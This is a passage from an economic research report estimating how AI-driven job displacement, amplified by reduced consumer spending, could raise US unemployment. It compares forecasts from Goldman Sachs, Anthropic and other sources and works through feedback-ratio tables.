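Forecasts of AI job losses differ partly because they count different things. According to Fortune (2026), economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate 25 per cent of American work hours, displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers and raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. The 25 per cent is work that AI could do, the 6 to 7 per cent is everyone who would lose a job over about ten years, and the 0.6 points is the additional people out of work at the same time.

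The feedback ratio applies mainly to the number of people out of work at any one time, because those who have found new jobs are earning and spending again. Multiplying it by the total number of people displaced over a decade would greatly exaggerate the further job losses.

### The main forecasts

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He has since put more weight on the work that AI leaves for people to do, but in November 2026 he still expected losses among entry-level office jobs, according to Puri (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he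 saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

Anthropic's economists now publish scenarios instead of a single warning. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over office work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment in 2030 would be 3.8 per cent without AI, 3.9 per cent in the modest scenario, 4.6 per cent in the substantial one and 11.9 per cent in the extreme one. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios. The modest scenario adds 1.6 per cent to GDP, which is close to OECD estimates.

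Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do. When they put the typical answers into the model, its unemployment rate rose to about 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes policies for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unprecedented level, but these are contingencies, not forecasts.

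Goldman raised its displacement estimate in the first half of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that by June Goldman economist Joseph Briggs put the figure at about 9 per cent of workers, or 15 million people over a decade. In an October note, Briggs wrote that AI could displace up to 9 per cent and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 per cent. Goldman based these figures on the effects of past technologies. Zhao, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that each 1 per cent gain in productivity has destroyed 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of jobs and lowered hiring by about 0.2 per cent. Goldman expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent, which at the 0.6 per cent rate would displace 9 per cent of workers.

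| Forecast | What it counts | Figure | Does it include weaker demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment rate | 10–20% | He didn't say |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 to January 2026 | Peak rise in unemployment | 0.6 points | Yes, as far as past data contain it |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Workers displaced over the whole transition | Up to 9% | Yes, as far as past data contain it |
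| McKinsey | Workers who may need a new occupation by 2035 | 6–16 million | Not a forecast of job losses |
| Anthropic scenarios, September 2026 | Unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% | No |
| American public, August 2026 | Unemployment rate in 2030, using Anthropic's model | About 5% | No |

### The labour market in late 2026

Few Americans are losing their jobs, but employers aren't hiring many people either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 in early November, the lowest on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1 per cent of payrolls. Goldman expects this pattern to last through 2027 and AI displacement to have a larger effect after that.

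Companies have blamed AI for only a small part of these layoffs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman count of about 1,200 such layoffs in October and 208,000 since May 2023. The total over those three and a half years is about an eighth of the layoffs in a single ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that firms chose not to fill. It also leaves out the feedback, because a café that lays off a waiter after losing its office customers won't attribute the layoff to AI.

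The November jobs report was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and officials took 78,000 off earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). According to Rainey, hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs and shops lost 6,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by AI investment. Spending cuts by displaced workers would produce this pattern, but so would wages rising by 3 per cent a year while prices rise by 3.7 per cent, and one month of data isn't enough to separate the two effects.

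The clearest losses are among young people in exposed occupations, and *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews the evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 19 per cent employment gap between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations and those in less exposed ones. Tucker found a 12.4 per cent decline for workers aged 22 to 24, and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

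Researchers still disagree about how much of the 19 per cent gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI arrived. Young workers in the same occupations also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

### What the null results leave open

Most studies that compare occupations exposed to AI with other occupations have found no clear fall in employment. Meng and Chen tested how large a fall these studies could have missed. American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Meng and Chen's benchmark is a case in which employers turn all of this saved time into job cuts.

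Workers save about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes they spend using AI. In the benchmark case, all the saved time becomes lost employment, so an occupation that does 10 per cent of its work with AI employs about 3.6 per cent fewer people than one that doesn't use it. When Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, the data ruled out only falls larger than about 3.9 per cent. Their version of a study by Chandar ruled out only falls larger than 4.5 per cent, and the benchmark there was 3.5 per cent. Both limits exceed the benchmark, so all the saved time may have become lost employment.

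The same data are consistent with AI having removed no jobs. Meng and Chen chose parts of their method after seeing the results, and they assume that AI use in an occupation is proportional to its measured exposure.

National figures make the benchmark look unlikely, at least as a measure of unemployment. Losing 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of jobs would put roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million people out of those jobs. If all of them were still looking for work, they would make up between a third and just over half of the unemployed, which seems inconsistent with so few benefit claims. But they could have moved to other occupations or left the labour force.

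If the benchmark were true, weaker demand would eliminate the following shares of all jobs. Ratios from 0.10 to 0.50 roughly cover the ranges for the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) given earlier, and 0.25 is the central first-year value.

| Jobs lost directly | Further jobs lost, ratio 0.10 | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

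Studies that compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones would miss most of these further losses. Waiters and shop assistants are in the less exposed group, so when they lose their jobs, the gap between the two groups shrinks and AI appears to do less harm.

### Adding the feedback to a mild, a middling and a severe forecast

Korinek and colleagues state that their model leaves out the feedback, so their scenarios are a good place to add it. The next table multiplies the rise in unemployment in each scenario by the same three ratios. These calculations are original to this report and assume that everyone who loses a job in the later rounds keeps looking for work.

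| Scenario | Rise in unemployment due to AI | Extra, ratio 0.10 | Extra, ratio 0.25 | Extra, ratio 0.50 | Unemployment in 2030 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.1 points | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3.9–4.0% |
| Substantial | 0.8 points | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.7–5.0% |
| Extreme | 8.1 points | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.7–16.0% |

In the modest scenario, the feedback would be too small to notice. In the substantial scenario, it adds a few tenths of a percentage point to the unemployment rate, and forecasts made only a year ahead are often off by that much. In the extreme scenario, it could add as much unemployment as a typical recession.

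The ratio applies to the rise in unemployment, not to the number of people displaced. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Applying the central ratio to all 14 per cent would put the added unemployment at 3.5 points instead of 2.0.

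The table may still understate the feedback, because it counts only the unemployed. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 56.1 per cent. Workers as a group earn slightly more than they would without AI, but the economy can produce 8.3 per cent more, and most of the extra income goes to owners, who spend less of it. With the central first-year MPCs, a 25 per cent tax and 10 per cent imports, the labour-share formula puts sales about 1.6 per cent below what firms could produce. If jobs fell in proportion, the effect would be eight times the 0.2 points in the table. The same method gives a shortfall of 0.2 per cent in the modest scenario and 5.7 per cent in the extreme one.

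That larger estimate assumes that investment grows only as fast as the economy's capacity. In the substantial scenario, investment grows much faster, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 per cent bigger than it would be without AI. If capital is worth about three times annual output, firms would have to invest an extra 12 per cent of GDP a year until 2030, whereas the first-round fall in consumption is only about 1.3 per cent of GDP. Even if most of the new equipment came from abroad, demand would be too strong rather than too weak while this investment lasted.

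Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that capital grows faster in their model than past saving rates would allow. If firms invested less, the economy would gain less capacity, and investment would offset less of the fall in workers' spending. A forecaster who uses the GDP gains from these scenarios should therefore also assume the investment boom, and expect the feedback to appear mostly after the boom ends.

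### The same displacement over ten years or two

The speed of displacement affects how many people are out of work at once. Suppose AI displaces 9 per cent of workers in total, as in Goldman's latest estimate. Korinek and colleagues report that in normal times 22 per cent of unemployed Americans find a job each month. When displacement is steady, the number of displaced people without work settles at

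share of workers displaced each month / share of the unemployed who find work each month

If displacement is spread over ten years, 0.075 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month, and about 0.34 per cent are out of work at any time. If the same total number lose their jobs within two years, the monthly rate is 0.375 per cent, and 1.7 per cent are out of work at any time, five times as many.

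Finding work would probably also take longer. In Korinek and colleagues' survey, the typical respondent thought that someone displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Searches have already lengthened by about five weeks for people in AI-exposed jobs, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The table adds searches of eight and twenty months, with the longer one illustrating a badly overcrowded labour market. The further losses use the central ratio of 0.25.

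| Average search | Out of work at the peak, ten years | Out of work at the peak, two years | Further jobs lost, ten years | Further jobs lost, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (normal) | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 8 months | 0.6% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 months | 1.5% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The feedback ratio is likely to be higher in a fast transition. Over ten years, a central bank can offset small falls in demand as they happen, which is consistent with a ratio of 0.12, the low end of the national evidence. If displacement came too fast for the central bank to respond, the ratio would be closer to 0.34. With these ratios, weaker demand would eliminate about 0.04 per cent of jobs in a ten-year transition with job searches of normal length, and about 1 per cent in a two-year transition with eight-month job searches.

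Lower pay in new jobs narrows this difference. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less in their next job. If the loss is 15 per cent, re-employed workers at the end of the ten-year transition are losing pay equal to the earnings of 1.3 per cent of all workers, nearly four times what the unemployed are losing. The two-year transition then reduces total pay by 1.7 times as much as the ten-year one, compared with five times when only the unemployed are counted. Much of the feedback from slow automation would therefore come from re-employed workers, who are no longer in the unemployment figures.

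Some displaced workers never return to work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which displaced workers need retraining but instructors and places are limited. When the same automation takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, peak displacement rises from 2.6 to about 8.7 per cent of the workforce a year. Workers wait longer for retraining, and more of them give up and move to disability insurance or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent. They have less to spend but don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could make a fast transition look milder than it was. The model leaves out weaker demand, which would also make it harder for retrained workers to find jobs.

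Unemployment can rise even when most dismissed workers find new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage and competes with people for vacancies. About 94 per cent of dismissed workers find work again at some point, but unemployment still ends up 4.1 percentage points higher, partly because AI fills vacancies that would have gone to other job seekers.

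Slow adoption of AI so far is weak evidence that the whole transition will be gradual. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, with slow adoption at the start and end and faster adoption in the middle. Citadel Securities expects a slow transition because of the slow start and end, but on the curve that Levy Yeyati uses, displacement at its peak is 37 per cent faster than its average between 10 and 90 per cent adoption.

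A recession could also cause several years of displacement to happen in one or two. Briggs found that automation removes few jobs in a healthy economy and many more in a slowing one. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, such as typists and travel agents, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

This gives a rough upper limit for *g*, the number of jobs that employers automate for each job lost to weak demand. If AI disrupted occupations that make up a tenth of all jobs, an extra 4 per cent fall in employment in those occupations would be 0.4 per cent of all jobs, so *g* would be about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, since employers would have cut some of those jobs in a recession anyway. With a feedback ratio of 0.25, a *g* of 0.4 raises the total loss for each job initially automated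 from 1.25 jobs to 1.39.

### Forecasts that already include the feedback

Goldman's estimates are based on how unemployment changed after past productivity gains. If displaced workers spent less and restaurants closed as a result, those losses are already in the data, and so are the interest rate cuts and new spending that offset them. Adding 25 per cent to Goldman's figures would count the feedback twice.

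Correcting a forecast for the feedback makes sense only if AI differs from earlier technologies, for example because it moves more income from workers to owners for each gain in productivity, or because the central bank has less room to respond. Even applying the full central ratio would add only 0.15 percentage points to Goldman's forecast of 0.6.

Goldman's research also hints at how strong the feedback was in the past. Zhao reports that Goldman's economists measured the effect of productivity on unemployment both with data for the whole economy and by comparing industries. Comparing industries should miss most of the feedback, because lost spending is spread across all of them. Both methods found that a 1 per cent gain in productivity temporarily raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Either the feedback was small or policy largely offset it, although ranges this wide could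 easily hide a ratio of 0.1 or 0.2.

The Citrini scenario's unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent includes the feedback by design, so nothing should be added to it. Adding together the two estimates above for Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, one from unemployment and the other from the labour share, would count the unemployed workers' lost wages twice, because those wages are part of the fall in the labour share.

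### Whether spending or displacement is more uncertain

In forecasts for 2030, the amount of displacement is far more uncertain than the MPCs. In the substantial scenario, going from the lowest ratio to the highest raises the extra unemployment from 0.08 to 0.4 points, a factor of five. With the ratio held at 0.25, going from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the extra unemployment from 0.03 to 2.0 points, a factor of about 80.

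Goldman's own range is narrower. AEI, an American think tank, reports that Goldman's estimate of the peak rise in unemployment is just over half a percentage point if adoption takes a decade, 1.2 points if AI spreads faster or displaces more people than past technologies, and 2.4 points if both happen. The highest estimate is four or five times the lowest, about the same ratio as varying the MPC produces.

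For job losses that may already have happened, the choice of MPC matters more than the estimate of time saved, which ranges only from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of hours. This assumes that employers have turned all of the saved time into job cuts. If they have turned none of it into cuts, there is no feedback at any MPC.
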